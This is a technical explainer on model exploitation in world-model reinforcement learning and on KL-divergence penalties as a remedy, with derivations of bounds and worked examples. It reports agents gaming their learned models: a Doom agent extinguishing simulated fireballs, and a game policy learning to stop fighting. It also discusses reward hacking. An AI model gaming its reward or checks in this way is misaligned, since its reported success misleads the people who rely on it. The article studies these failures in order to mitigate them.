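# KL regularisation in world-model reinforcement learning and how well it prevents model exploitation

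## What is a world-model agent, and how does it exploit its model?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Running many trials is hard on a robot, on a road or in a very long game, so it helps to practise in a simulation. A world-model agent also has to learn the simulation. It fits a *world model*, usually a neural network, to records of what happened when it acted, then uses the model's predictions to choose or train its behaviour. This can lead to *model exploitation*, in which the behaviour comes to depend on the model's errors, so that predicted results improve while real ones stay flat or get worse. Some remedies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to keep some part of the system close to a reference. How well this works depends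 on which part is kept close, which reference is used and the order in which the divergence compares the two distributions.

### The parts of the agent

At each time step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action* and receives a *reward* (a number, possibly zero), and the environment moves to its next state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. When the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning.

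The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and the same reward after 17 steps counts for 0.84, so the agent earns a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return, and policy A is better than policy B if J(A) is larger than J(B).

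A world-model agent acts in the real environment, stores the transitions it observes, and adjusts its world model to make those transitions as probable as possible. It then uses the model to improve its policy and repeats the loop with the new policy. *Coverage* usually means how well the data include the states and actions that a policy would visit. Repeating the loop improves coverage where it is most needed, because the new policy's mistakes turn up in the next batch of data. In the *offline* setting, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and collects none itself. Murphy warns that a policy may then query the model at a state for which there are no data, "causing the policy to learn the wrong thing".

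An agent can use its world model in two main ways. Dreamer, a family of agents that dates from 2020, trains its policy on *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards that the world model generates. A rollout starts from a recorded state and typically runs for 15 to 20 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the return that would follow, and training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that did better than the critic estimated. When the agent acts in the real environment, it can use the policy alone.

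In model predictive control, the agent instead makes a new plan at every step. It proposes many sequences of future actions, uses the model to predict the return of each, and executes only the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from the state it actually reached. The cross-entropy method, a common way to search for the best sequence, samples sequences from a normal distribution, keeps those with the highest predicted returns, refits the distribution to them, and repeats.

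Planning and imagined training both search for a high *predicted* return, so either can favour a candidate because it is good or because the model overrates it. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), model error affects the immediate choice of action in planning, whereas in imagined training it carries on through updates to the policy and its value estimates. Replanning at least uses a new real observation at every step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a small gap between predicted and actual return on Acrobot Swingup, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. It suggests that the gap was small because the method combines a short horizon with replanning. That is plausible, but the result comes from one task with an accurate model, and the measurement did not separate the effects of the two.

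### The Doom player that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation appears in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) and its longer version, *World Models* (2018). Their agent played Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them, earning one point for every time step it stays alive. Episodes last at most 2,100 steps, about a minute of play, and the task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive episodes exceeds 750.

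One network compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The controller, or policy, had only 1,088 parameters and mapped the compressed frame and the recurrent network's memory to an action. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two networks on 10,000 recorded episodes of random play, then evolved the controller entirely inside the resulting model to survive there as long as possible. They put it into the real game only afterwards.

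In Ha and Schmidhuber's initial experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. Doom does not allow this, but the model was an approximation learned from random play. It could not keep the number of monsters right, and it sometimes generated sequences that broke the game's rules. The controller could also read all of the model's memory, which they compare to having access to the internals of a game engine. A search over controllers could therefore find movements that pushed that memory into states that favoured the agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

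They tried to remedy this by adding noise. Their model sampled each next frame from a probability distribution, and a *temperature* τ controlled the sampling. With τ near zero, the model almost always produced the most likely frame, and raising τ made unlikely frames more common. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one for 100 episodes of the real game. The scores are survival times, with the spread between episodes after the ± sign.

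| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent almost never died in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. The top row (τ = 0.1) probably shows a model failure rather than a learned exploit. According to *World Models*, the monsters at this temperature never fire, whatever the agent does, because sampling never selects the part of the distribution in which a fireball appears. Any controller would therefore have scored close to 2,100 in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber do not link the fireball-extinguishing policy to any row of the table, so the gaps at 0.5 and 1.0 may mix a learned exploit with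 model failure in unknown proportions.

From τ = 1.0 upwards the gap shrinks and then reverses. The controller from the τ = 1.15 model averaged 1,092 steps in the real game, well past the threshold and above the previous leader's 820, though its scores varied very widely. With more noise than that, the simulated game was too hard to learn much from. I think the most important practical point is that only the real-game scores in the right-hand column could identify the best setting. Choosing by the model's scores alone would have favoured τ = 0.1, which did worst of the five in the real game.

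*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) shows the same failure in a much larger game. It trained a policy for a ten-hero battle-arena game purely on imagined episodes of 1,400 ticks, and tested it in 60 real games per side after every update. In two runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to winning about half of its 60 real games on the stronger side, then fell to eight wins or fewer within another four to six updates, while its results inside the model steadily improved. Over one such collapse, the reward inside the model correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23). Real kills and real deaths correlated strongly with them (0.84 and 0.82), because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The world model predicted the fall of towers with 71% precision on its training data, but with only 29% precision on games played by the final policy, where it predicted 1.79 times as many falls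 as happened.

Kieto also tested each remedy separately, starting from the same policy. Removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and a KL penalty towards the starting policy prevented it. This is direct evidence that a KL term helps, though it comes from a single game.

### When the ranking flips

Most of the literature uses "model exploitation" loosely, for a policy that does well in the model and badly outside it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, gave it an exact meaning that rests on rankings instead of scores. Fix the task and its reward. Let J_real be the value of a policy under the environment's true transition probabilities and J_model its value under the learned ones. The model is exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B such that

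J_model(A) > J_model(B) and J_real(B) > J_real(A).

Suppose policy A scores higher than policy B in the model but lower in reality. An optimiser that compares them in the model will move from B to A, and real return will drop. The fireball-extinguishing policy is an example of A, with ordinary dodging as B. The temperature table fits this definition less well, because each controller in it got its score in a different version of the model, whereas the definition compares two policies in the same one.

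The definition requires only that such a pair exists, even if training never finds it. It also treats trivial and disastrous inversions alike, so the paper adds a graded version in which both gaps must exceed a margin ε. The theorems based on the definition show that inversions are almost unavoidable once the set of policies is rich enough.

Prediction error alone need not change which of two policies looks better, as a small example from the same paper shows. The environment has three states, one of which gives a reward of 1, and two actions. The first action tends to lead to the rewarded state and the second tends to lead away from it. The faulty model mixes the true transition probabilities, weighted 70%, with a uniform distribution, weighted 30%. From the rewarded state, the first action keeps the agent there with probability 0.7 in reality and 0.59 in the model, and the second does so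 with probability 0.1 in reality and 0.17 in the model. Every transition probability in the model is wrong. Yet among policies that each take the first action with one fixed probability in every state, those that take it more often do better both in reality and in the model, so every pair of these policies has the same order in both.

A model with a larger error can produce a smaller exploit. Two other models of the same three states do produce inversions. One has a worst-case error of 0.81, on a scale where 1 means no overlap between the predicted and true distributions, and inverts policies by at most 0.66 units of return. The other has a worst-case error of only 0.64 but an inversion of 4.35 units.

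Robotics researchers have begun to check directly whether world models rank policies correctly. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot policies, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, from the same 300 starting states in both a conventional simulator and a world model. The world model ranked all eight correctly. A baseline model misplaced several, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. In *GroundedDream* (2026), the two baselines instead overestimated success, especially for weak policies, which made weak and strong policies look alike. These tests are useful, but *PrimeSim* froze its policies for the comparison, and a model that ranks eight fixed policies perfectly can still be exploited when a policy is optimised against it for a million steps.

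A badly specified reward can lead to similarly disappointing behaviour even when the simulation is perfect, because the designer asked for the wrong thing. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a maze agent whose world model lets it pass through walls. One imagined rollout reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridor. A person asked which rollout does the task better may well choose the first, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic. The reward for reaching the goal quickly is sensible here, but the model's transitions are wrong.

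Model exploitation is formally close to *reward hacking*, which has the same definition except that the transitions stay fixed and two reward functions disagree about the ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of exploitation can be restated as reward hacking by constructing a suitable false reward. However, some cases of reward hacking cannot be restated as exploitation. Suppose the true reward function rewards pressing one button and the mistaken one rewards pressing another, whatever the state. The two functions rank policies in opposite ways, but an error about transitions could never cause this, because the reward does not depend on the state.

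Real systems mix the two. Many world models predict rewards as well as states, so *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses errors in the learned dynamics and the learned reward separately. An optimiser can exploit an inflated reward prediction just as it exploits an impossible transition, even though the formal definition holds the reward fixed. Kieto's collapse is also a mixed case. The model overestimated the reward from safe experience points, which was a prediction error, but the penalty for dying was part of the reward that the policy trained on, and together they made retreat look worthwhile.

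### KL divergence and its two directions

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) used the term "planner overfitting" before "model exploitation" became common, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. It found that in small random MDPs, planning over a restricted set of policies that act at random part of the time gave better results in the true environment. The best amount of restriction decreased as the amount of data increased.

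A KL term restricts the search more softly, by charging for departure from a reference. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It equals zero when p and q are identical and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Swapping p and q generally changes the answer, so KL is not a distance in the everyday sense.

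Take a state with two actions, left and right. The *reference policy*, perhaps an estimate of how a human player behaved, goes left with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01. A new policy chooses each half the time. Then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats,

KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.68 − 0.04 ≈ 0.64 nats.

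The first line is the *reverse* KL and the second is the *forward* KL. The reverse KL is larger here because the new policy goes right half the time, which the reference almost never does. If the reference never went right, the reverse KL would be infinite, while the forward KL would be only ln 2, about 0.69. If instead the new policy always went left and the reference still sometimes went right, the reverse KL would fall to 0.01, because the new policy would take only the reference's usual action. The forward KL would be infinite, because the new policy would never take an action that the reference sometimes takes.

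The choice between reverse and forward KL matters for exploitation because an exploit is often an action that the reference policy rarely or never took in that state. Reverse KL heavily penalises such an action. Forward KL, which Kieto used, mainly keeps the policy from dropping actions that the reference takes.

In its commonest form the term enters as a *KL penalty*. The agent maximises

J_model(policy) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

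where the weight β sets the price of a nat. In a one-step task with β = 1, moving from the reference to the fifty-fifty policy above would pay only if the predicted return rose by more than 1.61. With β at zero the agent trusts the model completely, and with a very large β it copies the reference.

Designers have used KL terms in five ways. The first keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, which discourages actions that have few examples in the data. The second sets a *trust region*, a limit on how far one update based on imagined rollouts may move the policy from its predecessor. The third keeps the policy's action probabilities close to the choices produced by a planner's search. The fourth is part of the world model's training, as in Dreamer, and keeps the model's prediction of the hidden state close to its estimate after the new observation arrives. The fifth defines a set of all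 the transition models within a given KL divergence of the fitted one, and the agent looks for a policy that does well under the worst of them.

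## Why would a KL limit on the policy reduce exploitation?

A world model learns from transitions collected by an earlier policy, the *data policy*. Its errors are usually largest for actions that the data policy rarely took, so a new policy that stays close to the data policy should run into fewer of them. Three mathematical arguments make this precise. One bounds the gap between predicted and real return, one derives the policy that a KL penalty produces, and one bounds the average model error that the new policy encounters. All three assume that the reference policy is the data policy or close to it.

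### The gap between predicted and real return

The best-known bound comes from Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, the paper that introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an agent that trains its policy on short imagined rollouts. For a new policy π,

J_real(π) ≥ J_model(π) − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ) ].

Here r_max is the largest possible reward magnitude. The other two quantities are measured in *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The model error ε_m is the distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions the data policy visits, at the time step where that average is largest. The policy distance ε_π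 is the largest distance, in any state, between the new policy's action probabilities and the data policy's. If the new policy's predicted return exceeds the old policy's real return by more than the bracketed term, its real return must also be higher than the old policy's.

The proof compares two runs, the data policy in the real environment and the new policy in the model. At each step the runs can come apart in two ways: the model predicts a different next state, or the new policy picks a different action. After t steps the distributions over states therefore differ by at most t(ε_m + ε_π), and the current action adds another ε_π. Multiplying by 2r_max, discounting and summing over time gives

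2r_max [ γ(ε_m + ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + ε_π / (1 − γ) ].

A second comparison, between the two policies in the real environment, gives the same expression without ε_m. The two expressions add up to the bracket, so the published constants are right. The factor 2r_max allows for rewards between −r_max and r_max. If rewards run only from 0 to r_max, the bracket can be halved.

A limit on KL also limits the total variation distance, which *Pinsker's inequality* bounds by √(KL/2). The bound holds for either direction of KL because total variation is symmetric. In the earlier example of a fifty-fifty policy and a reference that goes left 99% of the time, the distance is 0.49, and the bound is 0.90 using the reverse KL and 0.56 using the forward KL.

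The resulting guarantee is very weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of magnitude up to 1 and no model error on the data, the bracket is 360ε_π + 40ε_π, or 400ε_π. A guaranteed gap below 1 needs ε_π below 0.0025, and Pinsker's inequality ensures that only when the KL is below 2 × 0.0025², which is 0.0000125 nats. If the data policy chose between two actions with equal probability, the new policy could raise one action's probability from 50% to only 50.25%. With rewards between 0 and 1, the halved bracket permits 0.00005 nats. Return cannot exceed 10 in that case, so the bound guarantees nothing above 0.005 nats. Longer horizons tighten the limit, because the permitted KL shrinks with the fourth power of 1 − γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, the full bracket permits about a billionth of a nat.

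Some of the slack comes from adding up the errors linearly. After enough steps t(ε_m + ε_π) exceeds 1, although no two distributions can differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, fixed this for the simulation lemma, an older result that compares the value of one policy in two models. They tracked the overlap between the two state distributions, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step and never goes below zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a transition error of 0.1, the old lemma allows a value gap of 990, although the largest possible return is 100. The new bound allows 91, and they constructed a pair of two-state environments that attain it. For small errors, however, the two bounds are nearly the same. Applying the overlap argument to the policy distance in the example above would raise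 the permitted KL only from 0.00005 to about 0.000055 nats.

A more important source of slack is that the bound assumes nothing about the model's accuracy away from the data. Wherever the new policy departs from the data policy, the proof allows the model to be completely wrong. Using total variation also discards information contained in the reverse KL. If the reverse KL is finite, the new policy never takes an action that had zero probability under the data policy. A model that is exactly right about everything the data policy can do is therefore exactly right about everything the new policy can do. The true gap is then zero however large the KL, but the bound still allows a gap of 400ε_π.

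Janner and colleagues call their analysis "overly pessimistic". A second version of their bound covers rollouts that start from recorded states and run for k steps in the model, and it is tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model. They therefore measured how fast model error grows in practice. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept optimising the policy, and tested the model on each later policy without retraining it. The model's error rose with the later policy's KL divergence from the data policy, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This supports the intuition behind a KL limit, although the experiment did not vary a KL term. The agent they built from this work limited the length of rollouts but not the policy's divergence.

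Some guarantees don't depend on the policy distance. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) proves a bound that depends only on the model's error along the new policy's rollouts. Nobody can estimate this error from the recorded data, because the new policy may go where there is no data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a condition that doesn't depend on the policy, but it requires the model to be accurate in every state and for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no pair of policies can be inverted by more than 1 unit of return if the total variation error is at most 1/81 throughout. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on the error falls to about 1/10,000. A model trained on limited data is unlikely to meet this requirement for actions that rarely appear in the data, which is the practical reason for keeping the policy near the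 data instead.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

The return-gap bound covers every policy within a given distance, including ones that no optimiser would choose. For a single decision it is possible to calculate exactly which policy a KL penalty leads to. Let Q(a) be the value that the model predicts for action a. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)].

Define a candidate policy π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = β log [π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β log Z. Substituting this for Q(a) turns the objective into

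β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, usually written

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β).

The penalty multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with predicted value, at a rate set by β. The derivation assumes that the optimiser reaches the exact optimum, that the penalty uses reverse KL, and that the predicted values are fixed.

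Suppose there are three actions with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The model predicts values of 1, 0.8 and 10. The first two predictions are correct, but the third action is really worth 0. Without a penalty, the agent would always take the third action.

| Policy | Probability of the false action | Predicted reward | Real reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0 |
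| β = 1 | 90% | 9.07 | 0.10 | 5.87 |
| β = 2 | 9% | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| β = 3 | 2% | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The change between β = 1 and β = 2 is abrupt. To see where it happens, suppose the false action has reference probability p and the model rates it E higher than the others, which all have the same value. The false action takes more than half the probability when p exp(E/β) is larger than 1 − p, that is, when

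E > β log [(1 − p)/p] ≈ β log (1/p) for small p.

So an error wins when it exceeds roughly β log(1/π_ref). For a reference probability of 0.001 the logarithm is 6.9, and the false action in the example looks about 9 better than the alternatives. The changeover should come near β = 1.3, and at that setting the false action does get about 52%. (If the action is really worse than the alternatives, as here, the error must also make up that difference.)

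Making an action ten times rarer in the reference raises the threshold by only 2.3β, so protection grows slowly with rarity. Raising β raises the threshold in proportion, but it also suppresses real improvements. All three penalised policies in the table earn slightly or much less than the reference. The model correctly predicts that the first action is 0.2 better than the second, but β must be as low as about 0.2 for the agent to make much use of that difference. At that β, real reward would rise from 0.92 to 0.96 without the false value, but with it the agent would take the third action practically every time. The formula also depends only on predicted value, so a β of 3 would hold the third action's probability to 2% even if the action really were worth 10.

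The solution has the same form in a task with many steps. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) describes it as tilting the reference policy towards high-value actions, where an action's value includes all later rewards and KL penalties. This makes a single false transition more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that an action leads to a state where the reference policy would collect a reward of 1 at every step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, that error adds 99 to the action's value. If the reference policy takes the action with probability 0.001, β must exceed about 14 to keep the new policy's probability of taking it below half. At that setting, a genuine gain of 1 in return changes the odds between two actions by only 7%.

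### Carrying an error bound from the data to the new policy

A modeller can often estimate the model's average error on the data but needs to know its average error under the new policy. One way to connect the two is the largest ratio, across actions, of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's. For the optimal penalised policy, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call this ratio the coverage coefficient. They study language models, where it roughly measures how many samples from the reference it takes to find a good response. In a world model that never underrates an action, the average error under the new policy is at most the coefficient times the average error under the reference. In the three-action example, the reference's average error is 0.01. The coefficient is 897 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 3,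 and the new policy's average error is 8.97 and 0.20 respectively.

A single very rare action can make that ratio enormous even if the new policy hardly uses it. KL is more forgiving because it averages the logarithm of the ratio under the new policy. The bound it gives follows from the derivation above. No policy can score more than β log Z on the penalised objective, whatever function stands in for Q. Put in the model's error, e(a), defined as predicted value minus true value, and write E_π and E_ref for averages under the new policy and the reference. Rearranging gives

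E_π[e] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

This is the *change-of-measure inequality* of Donsker and Varadhan. It holds for every positive β, not only for the weight used in training, so we can choose the β that gives the lowest bound. The first term increases as the policy moves away from the reference. The second depends only on errors under the reference, and the exponential makes it depend heavily on the largest ones. The second term is finite only if those errors have thin enough tails, and heavy-tailed errors are much less favourable.

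If the errors under the reference follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the second term equals μ + σ²/(2β). The best choice is β = σ/√(2 KL), which gives

E_π[e] ≤ μ + σ √(2 KL).

A KL of 0.01 nats can then raise the average error of one decision by at most 0.14σ. This is a useful guarantee at a divergence where the return-gap bound gave none, although it does not yet cover a whole episode. A policy that used its entire KL allowance to favour overrated actions would reach this limit. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the same square-root limit for the reward that a language model can gain, provided that rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For somewhat heavier tails, the bound has an additional term proportional to the KL, so it grows faster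 as the policy moves away from the reference.

The bound depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. The errors in the three-action example have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.32 under the reference. If they were Gaussian, the average error could not exceed 0.10 at β = 3 or 1.1 at β = 1. The actual averages are 0.20 and 8.97, because all of the error comes from one large, rare mistake. The general inequality, which uses the true distribution of errors, gives nearly exact bounds of 0.21 and 9.0. But a designer would have to know about the rare mistake to calculate these bounds, and a test set of a few hundred recorded actions would probably not include it.

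The same inequality shows which errors a given penalty fully insures against. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, treat the KL penalty as a game against an imagined opponent who alters the rewards. In the notation used here, the opponent may choose any errors that satisfy

Σ π_ref(a) exp(e(a)/β) ≤ 1

in every state. For all such errors, real return is at least as large as the predicted return minus the KL penalty. The logarithmic term in the change-of-measure inequality is then zero or negative, so the penalty covers the whole error. But the condition is demanding, since any overrated action must be balanced by underrated ones in the same state. A model that only overrates fails it at every β. In the three-action example at β = 3 the sum is 1.027, and the penalised objective promises 0.98 where the real reward is 0.90. Brekelmans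 and colleagues also hold the transitions fixed and allow errors only in the reward, so their guarantee does not automatically cover a world model that predicts the wrong next state.

The closed-form policy and the change-of-measure bound apply only to the reverse KL. The return-gap bound also applies to the forward KL, which Kieto used, but it is far too loose to explain why that penalty worked.

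### Small divergences add up

An episode contains many decisions, and a policy that stays close to the reference at each one can still drift far from it overall. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. When two policies act in the same environment, whether real or imagined, the environment's terms cancel in the ratio between them. Only the policies' terms remain:

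KL(trajectories of π ‖ trajectories of π_ref) = E_π [ Σ_t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t)) ].

The sum covers the states that the new policy visits. A KL of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over an episode of 1,000 steps. In the Gaussian case, the average error in an episode's predicted return can then reach 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for one step.

Whether this does harm depends on how the errors are distributed across the episode. If each step has its own independent error of spread s, the total over 1,000 steps has a spread of only about 32s, and 4.5 times that is 141s, or 0.14s per step, which is no worse than before. The danger comes from errors that need to happen only once, such as a single imagined move through a wall. If such a move is available at every step and the reference takes it with probability one in a million, it would occur in about one episode in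 a thousand under the reference. A policy limited to 0.01 nats in each state could make the move with probability 0.16% per step, or at least once in 79% of episodes.

A penalty on the total KL is looser still, because the agent can concentrate its departures from the reference policy where they increase reward most. Always taking an action that the reference chooses with probability p adds log(1/p) nats. With ten nats, the agent can take, with certainty and once per episode, an action that the reference would choose only once in 22,000 times. Tirumala and colleagues discount the KL at each step along with the reward, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.01 nats per step adds up to only 1 nat. This makes the penalty small for departures late in the episode, though the agent also gains little from late rewards.

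### Rare errors and common errors

A KL limit should work best when the model overestimates an action that the reference almost never takes. In the example, always taking the third action gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. A policy can exploit an error on a common action with a much smaller divergence. Suppose the model correctly values the first and third actions at 1 and 0, but predicts 3 for the second action, which is really worth 0. This error is less than a third the size of the previous one, but always taking the second action gives a divergence of only 0.92 nats, because the reference already takes it 40% of the time. At β = 3, the setting that kept the third action's probability to 2% under the larger error, the policy takes the second action 56% of the time. Real reward falls from the reference's 0.60 to 0.44, while predicted reward is 2.13.

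The model should be more accurate about common actions because it has more data on them, but this is an assumption that the KL term does not enforce. A network that is too small, a hidden cause or a badly predicted reward can lead to large errors even on actions that the data policy took often. Small changes in action probabilities can also lead the agent into states that the data hardly cover, even when each action is common.

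A tighter limit does not remove inversions altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that inversions exist in any set of policies in which every action probability can vary slightly, unless the policies rank identically in the model and in reality, or all have the same value in one of the two. The policies within a fixed KL of a reference form such a set if the reference gives every action some probability. A smaller limit makes the policies more alike, so any inversion among them reduces real return by less, but it also leaves less room for genuine improvement.

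## Does anchoring the policy to recorded behaviour work?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the reference policy is the data policy or close to it. Designers rarely have a formula for the data policy, because the recordings may come from human players, earlier agents or both. They usually train a network to imitate the recorded actions (*behaviour cloning*), then freeze it and use it as the reference. One of the first agents to use a KL penalty against model exploitation had a simpler reference that did not depend on the data.

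### A reference that ignores the data

In *Imagined Value Gradients*, Byravan and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift and stack coloured blocks, using two camera views and readings from the arm's joints. Their world model is fully differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted return of a five-step imagined rollout, and adjust the policy accordingly. Byravan and colleagues warned that this optimisation was "prone to exploiting modelling errors", and added a KL penalty to counteract this.

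Their reference was a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for each of the arm's five controls in every state. If the policy draws a control from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reverse KL for that control is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

Moving the mean from 0 to 1 costs 0.5 nats, and shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 costs 1.8 nats. The penalty therefore discourages extreme commands and nearly deterministic ones. This could still hinder exploitation, since a policy that acts partly at random cannot easily carry out an exploit that needs a precise movement. But the cost is the same for a command that appears in thousands of recordings as for one that appears in none, so the penalty does nothing to keep the agent near its data. It was also small. At the chosen weight of 0.01, the 1.8 nats cost 0.018 units of reward per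 step, in a lifting task that pays up to 2. (The published formula adds the penalty to the reward instead of subtracting it, which is almost certainly a slip.)

The agent learned to stack blocks about twice as fast as two agents without imagined rollouts. One of those two used the same kind of KL penalty at a weight of 0.001, so the presence of a penalty does not explain the difference. Byravan and colleagues chose a weight of 0.01 from a sweep, but they did not publish the sweep's results or report a run without the penalty.

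The closest test of removing the KL term reused a trained world model but replaced the policy with cross-entropy planning, which had no such term. This variant failed to stack the blocks, and the paper suggests this may be because it over-exploited the model. But the planner also searched for actions differently from the policy. A variant that kept the policy and changed only how gradients were estimated also did worse than the full agent, so the planner's failure is weak evidence that the KL penalty helps.

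Another experiment suggests that the penalty had limits. The full agent averages its gradients over rollouts of different lengths, which gives less weight to distant predictions. It learned stably from rollouts of up to 20 steps with averaging, but learning from 20-step rollouts failed completely without it, probably because errors accumulated. The penalty seems to have stayed on in these runs. If so, it could not compensate for the errors of long rollouts by itself. The agent also trained online, so new data could correct the model.

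### Dreamer 4 and its policy loss

Dreamer 4 learns entirely offline and uses a policy cloned from recorded behaviour as its reference. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to gather wood, make a series of better tools, mine iron and find a diamond.

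In the first of three training phases, the world model learns to predict the video from past frames and actions. The second phase adds outputs for rewards and actions, and trains the policy to imitate the human players on sequences in which they accomplish one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. The third phase freezes a copy of this policy as the reference and improves the original on imagined rollouts.

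For each action in a rollout, the agent calculates the *advantage*, which is the return along the rollout minus the return that the critic expected from that state. It sorts the imagined states into a set D⁺, where the advantage is zero or positive, and a set D⁻, where it is negative. It then minimises

L = (1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ_{D⁻} ln π(a|s) − α/|D⁺| · Σ_{D⁺} ln π(a|s) + β/N · Σ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)).

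The first term lowers the probability of actions that did worse than expected, and the second raises the probability of the rest. Each of these terms is an average over its own set, so with α = 0.5 the two sets have equal influence whatever their sizes. The third term is the reverse KL from the cloned policy, averaged over all N imagined states, with β = 0.3.

The first two terms come from PMPO, an algorithm introduced in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024). PMPO needs a KL term even with no world model to exploit. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a loss that falls as bad actions become less likely can keep falling indefinitely. The paper reports that learning from bad examples is stable only with a term that holds the policy near a reference.

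The original algorithm used the forward KL. Hafner and colleagues switched to the reverse KL to keep the policy within "the space of reasonable behaviors". The reverse KL lacks the forward KL's infinite penalty for dropping an action, but the loss is less likely to diverge here. The policy generates its own imagined actions, so as a bad action becomes rarer, it also appears less often in D⁻.

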